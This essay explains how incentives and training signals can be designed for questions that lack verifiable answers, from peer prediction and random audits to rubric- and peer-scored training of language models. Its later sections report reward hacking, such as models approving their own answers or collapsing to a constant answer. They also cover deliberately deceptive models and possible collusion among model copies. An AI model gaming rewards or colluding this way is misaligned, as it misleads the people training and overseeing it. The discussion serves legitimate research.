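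Peker's *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* describes two experiments on a version of this idea. In one, the payments led people to seek out costly information and reveal it. In the other, run online in a more natural setting, people were more likely to admit to stigmatized behavior they could easily have denied. The simplicity is also an advantage, since Lehmann's review of the field concludes that intuitive schemes may be easier to test and use. But the tax question and the name-recognition question both concern facts respondents already know about themselves. Getting someone to reveal such a fact is much easier than getting them to work out what the stimulus did.

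### What counts as truth on questions of value

When a survey uses the truth serum to ask whether people prefer red or white wine, an answer is true if it matches the respondent's own taste. *Collective Revelation* explains that the theory assumes each person's preference is like an independent random draw, with odds that everyone knows. An economist's answer about whether the stimulus was worth its cost can be true in the same sense, if it is what the economist really thinks. A sponsor could learn from such answers how economists weigh jobs against debt, but not how they ought to weigh them.

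Some researchers want to go further and treat surprisingly common answers as more likely to be correct. This can work well on factual questions. Suppose 65% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and predict that only 10% will disagree. The other 35% know that it is Harrisburg, but they know the mistake is common, so they predict that 30% will get it right. The average prediction for Harrisburg is 17%, but 35% choose it, so it is surprisingly common even though most people are wrong.

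In *Surprising Popularity*, Robin Hanson notes that this method needs no later verification, so people could apply it to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. But a moral view can be more common than people predict for reasons other than being correct. Suppose 20% of people think eating meat is wrong and predict that 15% will agree with them, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 7%, so the view that eating meat is wrong is surprisingly common. This shows that the people who hold it are better at estimating public opinion. It supports their moral view only if people with moral insight tend to understand why others get the question wrong, as people who know the capital of Pennsylvania do.

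The proof behind self-resolving markets requires each person's evidence to be independent given the true answer. If a question of value has no true answer, this condition has no clear meaning. The market could still run, and its final forecast would show where a discussion among its participants had ended up. But a market among slaveholders in 1850 on whether slavery was wrong would probably have paid the people who moved the forecast toward "no". A sponsor who wants to use such a market for moral questions therefore has to decide beforehand whose judgment to trust, and the payments can't help with that decision.

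## Checking a random few

Some questions, such as whether a published experiment would give the same result again, stay unresolved only because settling all of them would cost too much. A random audit avoids most of that cost. Forecasters give a probability for every question, and the sponsor picks a few at random, settles those carefully and pays according to the results. Forecasters don't know which questions the sponsor will pick, so they have a reason to answer all of them well. Unlike peer prediction, an audit compares some of the forecasts with the truth.

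### One check in twenty

Take the sponsor who pays $100 minus 100 times the Brier score. A forecaster who is 80% sure of an answer and says so earns $96 if right and $36 if wrong, or $84 on average. Now suppose the sponsor can afford to settle only one question in 20. It pays 20 times the usual amount on that question and nothing on the others. The expected payment per question is

(1/20) × (20 × $84) = $84

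Multiplying the payment by 20 offsets the one-in-20 chance of being checked, whatever the forecaster reports, so honesty still has the best expected payment. The afternoon of research is still worth $9, rather than the 45 cents it would be worth without the larger payment.

Random selection also prevents the distortion in the forgery example, where the laboratory settled most of the forgeries but few of the genuine paintings. The sponsor can check some questions more often than others, as long as it adjusts the payments. If a question has a one-in-five chance of being checked, the sponsor should pay five times the score when it is checked.

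The drawback is risk, as the table shows for the forecaster who is 80% sure. In the last row, everyone starts with $75, which is what a person who knows nothing would earn. The sponsor then multiplies by 20 only the difference between $75 and the usual payment.

| Scheme | Right | Wrong | No check | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | $96 | $36 | – | $84 | $24 |
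| Check 1 in 20, pay 20 times the score | $1,920 | $720 | $0 | $84 | $382 |
| Check 1 in 20, starting from $75 | $495 | −$705 | $75 | $84 | $114 |

Starting from $75 reduces the risk, but a forecaster who turns out to be wrong owes the sponsor $705. If the sponsor can't collect and pays nothing, forecasters can earn more by exaggerating their confidence. Reporting 100% instead of 80% raises the payment for a right answer to $575, and a wrong answer still pays nothing. Even someone who knows nothing does better by claiming to be certain, since they then earn $287.50 on average when checked, instead of $75.

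Paying 20 times the score never puts forecasters in debt, but it requires very large prizes. If the sponsor can't pay more than $500 on any question, it can multiply the score by at most 5, and the afternoon of research is worth only $2.25.

### Auditing published research

SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, collected forecasts of whether findings in the social and behavioral sciences would replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study with new data would find the same effect. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) describe the program's prediction markets in *Replication Markets*. They planned to cover 3,000 claims but expected other teams to carry out only about 100 replications with new data and 150 with existing data, or about one check for every 12 claims.

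They worried that traders would guess which studies the program would pick and neglect the rest. The program might also want to use the forecasts to decide which studies to repeat, and traders could then manipulate prices so that the studies they had bet on were selected. Their answer to both problems was a decision market, in which the choice of studies depends partly on chance. If every study has some chance of being selected, and payments are larger when that chance is smaller, traders have a reason to forecast all of them accurately.

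In four earlier projects, researchers used prediction markets to forecast 104 replications, and the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly. But those projects set out to replicate every study in the markets, so although they show that people can forecast replications, they don't show how forecasters behave when checks are rare.

About half of the claims that SCORE tested replicated. PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), a summary from an association of population researchers, describes human experts as reasonably accurate at predicting which ones would. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that helped run the program, calls the relationship between predictions and outcomes modest. Neither summary reports whether forecasters put more effort into claims that seemed likely to be checked. COVID-19 restrictions also delayed replications, and a late check weakens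 the reward just as a distant event does.

### Spot checks or peer prediction?

A sponsor who can check only a few answers could use peer prediction to set the pay for the others, or pay a flat sum for each. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the flat sum often works better.

The paper's main example is a class in which students grade each other's essays and teaching assistants regrade some of them. A student can make the effort to read an essay carefully or, with no effort, glance at something like its length. In the model, length is unrelated to quality, but every student sees the same length and can base a grade on it.

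Let p be the chance that an assistant regrades the essay, and W the flat sum for essays that nobody regrades. If there is a check, a careful student expects to earn H and a lazy one L. Careful reading costs c. The two students expect

careful: p·H + (1 − p)·W − c

lazy: p·L + (1 − p)·W

The flat sum is the same in both lines, so careful reading is worthwhile when p is at least

c / (H − L)

Suppose half the essays are good, assistants always grade correctly, and careful students are right 90% of the time. Careful reading takes effort that a student values at $1, and agreeing with the assistant earns $10. H is then $9 and L is $5, so the assistants need to check 25% of the essays. Careful reading is the best choice for each student regardless of what the others do.

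Now suppose that instead of the flat sum, students earn $10 on each unchecked essay if they agree with another student. Two careful students agree 82% of the time, while two who grade by length always agree. Each student expects 9p + 8.2(1 − p) − 1 dollars if everyone is careful, and 5p + 10(1 − p) if everyone is lazy. Careful grading pays better only if p is above about 48%, so paying for agreement, which is called peer prediction, nearly doubles the number of checks needed.

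This happens because peer prediction rewards students for doing what the rest of the group does. The checks then have to outweigh the benefits of being lazy together, whereas with a flat sum they only have to make effort worthwhile for each student individually.

The general proof requires that lazy agreement would be stable, and would pay everyone at least as well as honesty, if there were no checks and careful reading took no effort. Gao and colleagues show that this is true of simple output agreement, the schemes that compare agreement across tasks, and several relatives of the Bayesian truth serum. Their proof doesn't cover the original truth serum, which works only with an unlimited number of people, or the hotel-review scheme, which works only with probabilities known in advance.

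Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. One is that the payment for a match is fixed. In the example, raising it from $10 to $100 would reduce the necessary checks from 25% of essays to 2.5%. The arithmetic is the same as for paying 20 times the score, and the same limits on payments apply. Gao and colleagues also assume that people earn a separate payment for each task, but a tournament that ranks everyone can often motivate them for less money.

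For unresolvable questions, the most important assumption is that lazy people all agree. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, careless workers answered at random. When everyone worked at 60% of full effort, paying them for matching answers motivated them better than checking 60% of the tasks would have. But Xu and colleagues assumed that people honestly report whatever they find, and they accept that lazy agreement is a real danger. For example, people who rate chatbot answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true. On a question like the effect of the stimulus, forecasters could likewise agree by repeating the best-known estimate, so the warning about peer prediction seems to apply.

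The sponsor can save more checks by making the chance of a check depend on the answer. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) considers a case where 80% of assignments are good, three students grade each one, and students earn a reward only if they match an assistant's grade. The reward is worth 25 times the effort of careful grading. With a fixed rate, assistants have to grade half the assignments. They need to grade only 18% if the teacher checks about 29% of students who report "bad" and 10% of those who report "good". Lazy students are tempted to report "good" because most assignments are, and checking "bad" reports more often makes an honest "bad" more rewarding.

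### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

An experiment in 2019 applied random checks to historical claims. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialization was more favorable to it than the continent's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of how likely it was to be true.

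Nineteen forecasters, recruited mainly from forecasting and effective altruism circles, then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude after about 45 minutes of research on each claim. They earned a base fee, plus a bonus for improving on the group's combined forecast. She randomly selected eight of the ten claims and spent six hours researching them.

The combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that happened. Van Nostrand's first estimates scored about −4, similar to giving it a 5% chance. A separate group of online crowdworkers did about as badly, but they had less time and didn't know who would judge the claims.

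The forecasts were good but expensive. A forecast from the group cost about 20% more than having Van Nostrand research the claim herself, even without counting the organizers' time. A dollar spent on the forecasters reduced uncertainty about 72% as much as a dollar spent on her. The organizers point out that the same number of checks could support forecasts on 100 claims if they raised the rewards in proportion. At these prices, that would save Van Nostrand time but not money. A smaller group might be cheaper, since the first two forecasts on each claim provided most of the improvement.

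The experiment also provides little evidence about rare audits, because Van Nostrand checked 80% of the claims. Forecasters might have worked less carefully if she had checked 5%. The sample was small, and the group's forecasts had been poor in two even smaller earlier trials. Before judging the claims, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their opinions removed, which may have moved her conclusions toward their forecasts.

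### A fact or a later judgment

Repeating a psychology experiment produces new data, which can surprise both the forecasters and the sponsor, though it can also mislead, since a real effect may fail to appear by chance. Van Nostrand's research instead produced a more careful opinion. A historian might eventually find records that settle some of her claims, such as one about French and British wages. But no amount of spending will settle what the 2009 stimulus did. An audit of that question can only pay for a better judgment, so forecasters earn money by predicting what the judge will decide.

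Suppose a sponsor asks whether the stimulus lowered unemployment by more than one percentage point at the end of 2010, and might later have a panel of economists spend six months on the question. Let a be the chance that the panel says yes if the true answer is yes, and b the chance that it says yes if the true answer is no. A forecaster who believes that yes has probability p should report

p·a + (1 − p)·b

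With p = 0.7, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, the best report is 65%. If the panel relies on a model that answers yes 90% of the time whatever the truth, the best report is 90%, and the forecaster's research doesn't change it. A sponsor who knew a and b could calculate the forecaster's belief from the report, as long as a and b weren't equal. But nobody can measure a and b for counterfactual questions, because there are no cases with known answers to test the panel on.

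Forecasters have a better incentive if the judge reports a probability, learns everything they know and interprets it as they would. A forecaster's best prediction of the judge's probability is then their own probability, as in self-resolving markets. Showing Van Nostrand the forecasters' sources therefore had an advantage as well as a risk, because a forecaster who found an important document could expect her to take it into account.

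A sponsor can also audit the judge. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and judged them again. Her conclusions barely changed. That makes her predictable, which forecasters need, but she could have made the same mistakes both times. The forecasters may also have shared some of her assumptions, because many came from her intellectual community.

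A forecaster asked whether the stimulus was worth its cost would earn the most by predicting how the judge weighs jobs against debt. More time might make the judge's view better informed and more consistent, but a forecaster with different values would still earn more by reporting the judge's view than their own.

### Training AI on rare expert evaluations

An expert might need a day to evaluate one long policy analysis, while training a model can require thousands of scores. Suppose a model writes 1,000 analyses and experts evaluate a random 50. Multiplying those scores by 20 would, on average, push the model in the same direction as evaluating all 1,000. But a model in training doesn't normally decide how hard to work based on the odds of a check, so the trainers don't need the larger reward to maintain its effort and could simply train on the 50 evaluated analyses. Either way, they have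 much less information than they would from 1,000 evaluations. Random selection is still useful because it keeps experts from evaluating only the analyses that are easiest to judge.

Audits can do more to motivate the people who label training data. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a company that pays annotators to choose the better of two chatbot answers and gives them a bonus if they do well on hidden test items. They assume that annotators dislike risk and that payments have upper and lower limits. Under these assumptions, the company's loss compared with an ideal contract shrinks slowly as checks are added. With n checks, the loss is proportional to 1/√(n·log n), so going from 25 checks to 100 reduces it by a little more than half.

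They conclude that test items should look like ordinary ones and have highly certain answers. In experiments with paid participants, such items revealed people's behavior better than a standard survey technique for catching inattention. But requiring certainty again favors questions that are easy to check. An annotator could work carefully on clear cases and guess on contested ones, and the test items would not reveal it.

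Replication forecasts are a small test of what programs can learn from expensive outcomes. In a competition that began in 2025, teams used the results of existing replications to build automated methods for predicting new ones. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares each team's best entry with a Brier score of 0.25, the score a program would get by always answering 50%. The last two columns show how many claims replicated among the fifth that the programs rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest.

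| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Highest-rated fifth | Lowest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the lowest | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Choosing each team's best entry after the fact makes these results look somewhat better than they were, but the programs had clearly learned something useful by the second round. The third round used claims from a different project, on health behavior, and the programs overestimated how likely their highest-rated claims were to replicate. Their estimates may have reflected the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds, although 41 claims are too few to be sure.

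The organizers could see this problem because they had replicated the new claims. If a company trained a model to predict expert evaluations of economic policy and then used it on foreign policy, it would need experts to evaluate a new random sample. If the model's scores differed from the experts', the company would still have to decide which to trust.

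## Training language models where there is no answer key

Expert evaluations are too scarce to supply most of the scores that training needs, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Some researchers break an open-ended task into parts that a program or another model can check. Others apply peer prediction to language models, rewarding an answer for how much it helps predict other models' answers.

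### Rubrics and checklists

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) give each question its own marking scheme. A language model turns a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model into 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A second model decides which criteria a new answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

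A rubric for the question of what the 2009 stimulus did to unemployment might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the CBO's range | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains why nobody can observe the economy without the law | 0.7 | No |
| Mentions the law's cost | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids treating the number of funded jobs as the law's effect | 0.9 | Yes |

The answer's reward is 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. In another version, the marker reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better.

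Gunjal and colleagues tested the second version on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. They trained a small model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% if, during training, the marker was given no guidance, 31.7% if it was given a reference answer, and 35.9% if it was given a rubric based on a reference answer. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%, so written criteria helped even without an expert's answer.

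HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favors a model trained on them. But in a separate experiment on science questions, training with rubrics also beat training with unguided marking by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so that gain can't come from writing answers that please a marker.

A checklist is a rubric with equal weights. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a response must mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and contain exactly three bullet points. A response that meets two of these requirements scores 2/3. Checking the items separately also makes the marker more reliable. One marker approved only 48% of correct responses when it judged them whole, but it recognized 87% of the requirements that had been met when it judged each one separately. If its errors on different items are independent,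 averaging the item scores reduces the noise further.

Training with these checklists raised a model's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with a program that checked every requirement perfectly raised it to 88.9%. The quality of the checklists mattered a lot. With the same marker and a shorter training run, the score reached 82.4% when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, but only 75.1% when the model being trained wrote them.

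Letting a model mark its own answers is also risky. When Dash and colleagues tried this, the model's IFEval score fell to 55.1%, because it could raise its reward by approving more of its own answers instead of improving them. Training the model on correctly marked examples and penalizing suspicious approvals prevented this drop and raised the score to 77.0%.

Dash and colleagues knew that the checklists worked because a program could verify every requirement in these experiments. We can infer little from the results about a criterion such as "weighs the evidence fairly", because no program can check whether the marker judged it correctly.

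### Using a good answer as the key

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, compare each answer directly with a reference answer instead of using a marker. Before training, a language model lists the reference's main points and the keywords that express each one. During training, a program looks for those keywords in the new answer. The answer's score for each point is the number of keywords in the longest sequence that both answers contain in the same order, divided by the number of keywords in whichever answer has more. If the reference has "CBO", "unemployment", "0.3" and "1.9", and the new answer has all but "unemployment" in the same order, it scores 3/4. Other small programs check style, such as length and formatting.

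A model with 3 billion parameters trained with this method averaged 31.1 across five tests of chat and instruction following, compared with 28.8 with a reward model and 28.3 with rubrics. That is a good result for a reward that takes so little compute. But the program doesn't check how an answer connects the keywords, so "The CBO estimated that the law *raised* unemployment by 0.3 to 1.9 points" would get full marks for the point above. A sound argument that isn't in the reference answer would earn nothing. Jiang and colleagues use up to three references per question, which helps with differences in wording but still limits the reward to what those references contain.

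Zhang and colleagues at Baidu developed a multiple-choice method that rewards a model for picking the better of two responses, so the model at least has to compare whole answers. Practice in comparing seems to matter. When they used the same pairs to train the model directly toward the preferred responses and away from the others, its average score was 33.8, compared with 40.8 for the multiple-choice method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the multiple-choice training also included some training with a reward model. The benefit was much smaller for a model that hadn't already learned to reason at length. It scored only half a point higher with the multiple-choice method than with ordinary reward-model training.

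However, the model only has to pick the better of the answers it is shown. If both answers about the stimulus leave out the added debt, the model can earn the full reward without detecting the omission.

### What a rubric leaves out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied prolonged training on rubrics. They had three leading AI models judge a trained model's medical answers against those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

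In some of their experiments, part of the problem was a weak marker that gave credit for criteria the answers hadn't met. During medical training with this marker, the share of new credits that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger marker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. But the reversal in the judges' preferences came from a model trained with the stronger marker, so better marking alone doesn't solve the problem.

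Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics were partly to blame. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to whether answers contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to whether they were correct or avoided faults. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on rubrics with a different balance. In addition, all the judges were language models, which may share blind spots, and each configuration was trained only once.

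The stimulus example shows why the gap is hard to close. Under the criterion "weighs the added debt against the jobs saved", a marker will probably accept any sentence that mentions both and reaches a conclusion. To reward only good weighing, whoever writes the rubric would have to decide how much debt a job is worth, which is the question the model was supposed to answer. The criterion could instead require that the weighing be sound, but then the marker would have to make the same overall judgment that the rubric was meant to replace.

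Researchers have since proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so that a model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list, but this can't add a criterion that nobody thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, which helps only with defects that a person or program can find.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

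Peer prediction doesn't need a list of criteria. In the version by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much smaller model, the scorer, estimates how likely another model's answer is, both before and after reading the answer being scored. The score is

ln P(other's answer given this one) − ln P(other's answer)

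added up over the other models. Suppose the scorer initially gives the other answer a probability of 20%. If reading this answer raises the probability to 50%, the score is ln(0.5/0.2), or about +0.92. If a misleading answer lowers it to 10%, the score is about −0.69.

The answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long and include the model's reasoning. The scorer estimates a probability for every word, so the reasoning affects the score far more than the conclusion does.

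The method works like the hotel-review scheme, except that the scorer estimates the probabilities, which the website had to know in advance. Qiu and colleagues expect it to favor well-informed answers because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong, while a wrong answer doesn't help much in predicting a correct one.

If all the models and the scorer share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average reward. Agreeing to answer "yes" every time should bring no reward if the scorer's predictions account for the agreement, because it would already give "yes" a probability of 100%. But if the scorer gives "yes" a probability of only 20%, and raises that to 90% after another model answers "yes", each model gets a reward of ln(4.5), or about 1.5. The design includes a reward that could train the scorer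 to predict accurately, but Qiu and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments.

They also prove that honesty is approximately the best choice when models start from different beliefs, provided that there are enough models and scorers from the same population. The number of each that guarantees this is

16 · (I + L)/ε · ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

where I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far beliefs can differ, A is the number of possible answers, ε is the most a model could gain by lying and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I and L both 1, four possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,470 models and as many scorers. The experiments used only a handful of each, so they have to stand on their own results.

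### Tests with deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and philosophy, and hid the answer keys. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. A model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama, scored the answers. The researchers then took a copy they had trained to give deceptive answers and trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones.

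This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. It also worked better than using a model judge to rate the answers, even one with 7 billion parameters. A tiny model could therefore help correct a much larger one without being able to supply the answers.

The result is limited, though. The same training made little difference to an ordinary Llama model not taught to deceive. It seems to have restored honesty that the deceptive model had lost, and there is no sign that it taught that model anything new. Three of the four copies were also honest, so there were usually good answers to prefer.

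In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well peer prediction and model judges could tell honest answers from deceptive ones. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction tended to do better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the models were over 100 times the scorer's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on witnesses, so their honesty matters more than it does to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone.

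The trend is less regular in their detailed results. When honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, a scorer with half a billion parameters scored the honest version higher on 80% of them. The share was only 44%, worse than chance, for a scorer with 3 billion parameters, but 74% for one with 7 billion.

### Do high scores mean correct answers?

Because an honest model can still be wrong, Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores predicted whether an answer was correct, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlations, where 0 means no relationship.

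| Size of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with small scorers, but the best result in the table came from the largest judge. As Qiu and colleagues point out, correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for a good measure, but that doesn't explain why the correlation was negative for the larger scorers.

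Qiu and colleagues also compared average scores with average accuracy in different subjects, which gives higher correlations. The correlations were about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suggest that models' starting beliefs may differ more outside science. The method worked worst in some of the subjects whose questions are most like unresolvable ones, and even those questions had answer keys.

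A user also has to choose a scorer, since results vary so much between them. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. To assess the effect of the stimulus, a user would have to pick a scorer based on its results on other kinds of question. The differences between subjects make it doubtful that the best scorer on those questions would also be the best on this one.

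### Errors that models share

Peer prediction can reward a mistake if other models make it too. Suppose the scorer assigns a 30% probability to another model's mistaken answer. Reading an answer with the same mistake raises this probability to 60%, while reading the correct answer lowers it to 20%. The mistaken answer then earns +0.69 and the correct one −0.41. A correct answer could still score well if it explained why the mistake is easy to make, but only if the small scorer could follow the explanation.

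Language models share many mistakes, partly because they train on similar data. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

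Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how such correlations affect agreement. If two models accept false claims at rates p1 and p2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they will both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1·(1 − p1)·p2·(1 − p2))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they both accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 8.8%. In tests of 15 models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

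Choosing models from different developers may help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But the paper also found more shared errors among more accurate models, so the problem may not go away as models improve. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing different model families helped very little. When they read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that rate rose slightly.

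Some errors that models share can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share at least one error. But, as with the consistency checks on forecasts, the mistake goes undetected if both models accept only the false statement.

Qiu and colleagues addressed the concern that their method simply rewards similarity. They repeated the comparison with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and small scorers still did well. They also got similar results with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback. These checks are useful, but they all test whether the method can tell honesty from deception, not whether it penalizes a mistake that several honest models make.

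### Learning to agree

The honesty theorem shows that a model can't gain by being the only one to lie. It doesn't rule out several models gaining by lying together, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. In one test with four models and a scorer of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones as soon as two of the four were deceptive. But with a scorer of 360 million parameters, each deceptive model would generally have improved its score by switching to honesty, even when three models were deceptive.

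Models can collude without a secret agreement if trainers use copies of one model as its peers and update them together. A change that would lower one copy's score if only that copy changed could raise every copy's score if they all changed. The training experiment didn't test this because Qiu and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers in advance, so the model had no chance to discover new ways of scoring well.

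Majority-vote training, a simpler method, can lead a single model to an uninformative equilibrium on its own. The model answers a question several times and earns a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that trained this way on science questions and learned to answer 0 regardless of the problem. On one question, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It still earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

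Majority votes can still be useful. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, models can improve at first and collapse later. Safeguards include ignoring uncertain votes and stepping in before a wrong majority becomes fixed, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why these rewards can train a model much as verified ones do even when many votes are wrong, and whether the errors across a batch of questions share a pattern. A bias that affects every question won't cancel out the way errors that push the model in different directions can.

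*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses a score under which constant answers earn nothing. Suppose two models judge many claims. They both say "true" for 40% and both say "false" for 40%, and each of the two ways of disagreeing accounts for 10%. The score is based on

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15

If both models always said "true", the result would be 1 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. But the score depends on the square of the result, so a model that reversed all its answers would get −0.15 and score just as well. The scheme can reward models for being informative without determining which of their answers means "true".

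### Looking for consistent answers

Other methods search for a set of answers that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other, where a model can predict each label from the others. Its developers used such labels to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, without any human labels. The assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

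Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain how training a model for consistency can work without an answer key. The information comes from the text the model learned to predict in its earlier training. Training for consistency helps when that earlier training gave the model a good understanding of the subject. By the same reasoning, it should help less on questions where the text is mostly wrong or divided.

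In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that use no labels, and some that use labels only for easier tasks, on data where the truth is harder to identify. When they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining methods sometimes helped, but not reliably.

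Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would assign high confidence to the math and low confidence to the politics, but all these methods assigned about the same confidence to both. The mixture is somewhat artificial, as the researchers admit, and they didn't test the method used for the Claude assistant, only a related one that needs fewer resources. Even so, a trainer who used labels like these to teach a model about the stimulus could end up rewarding one party's view of it. The labels would be consistent, the method would seem confident, and there would be no answer key to reveal the mistake.
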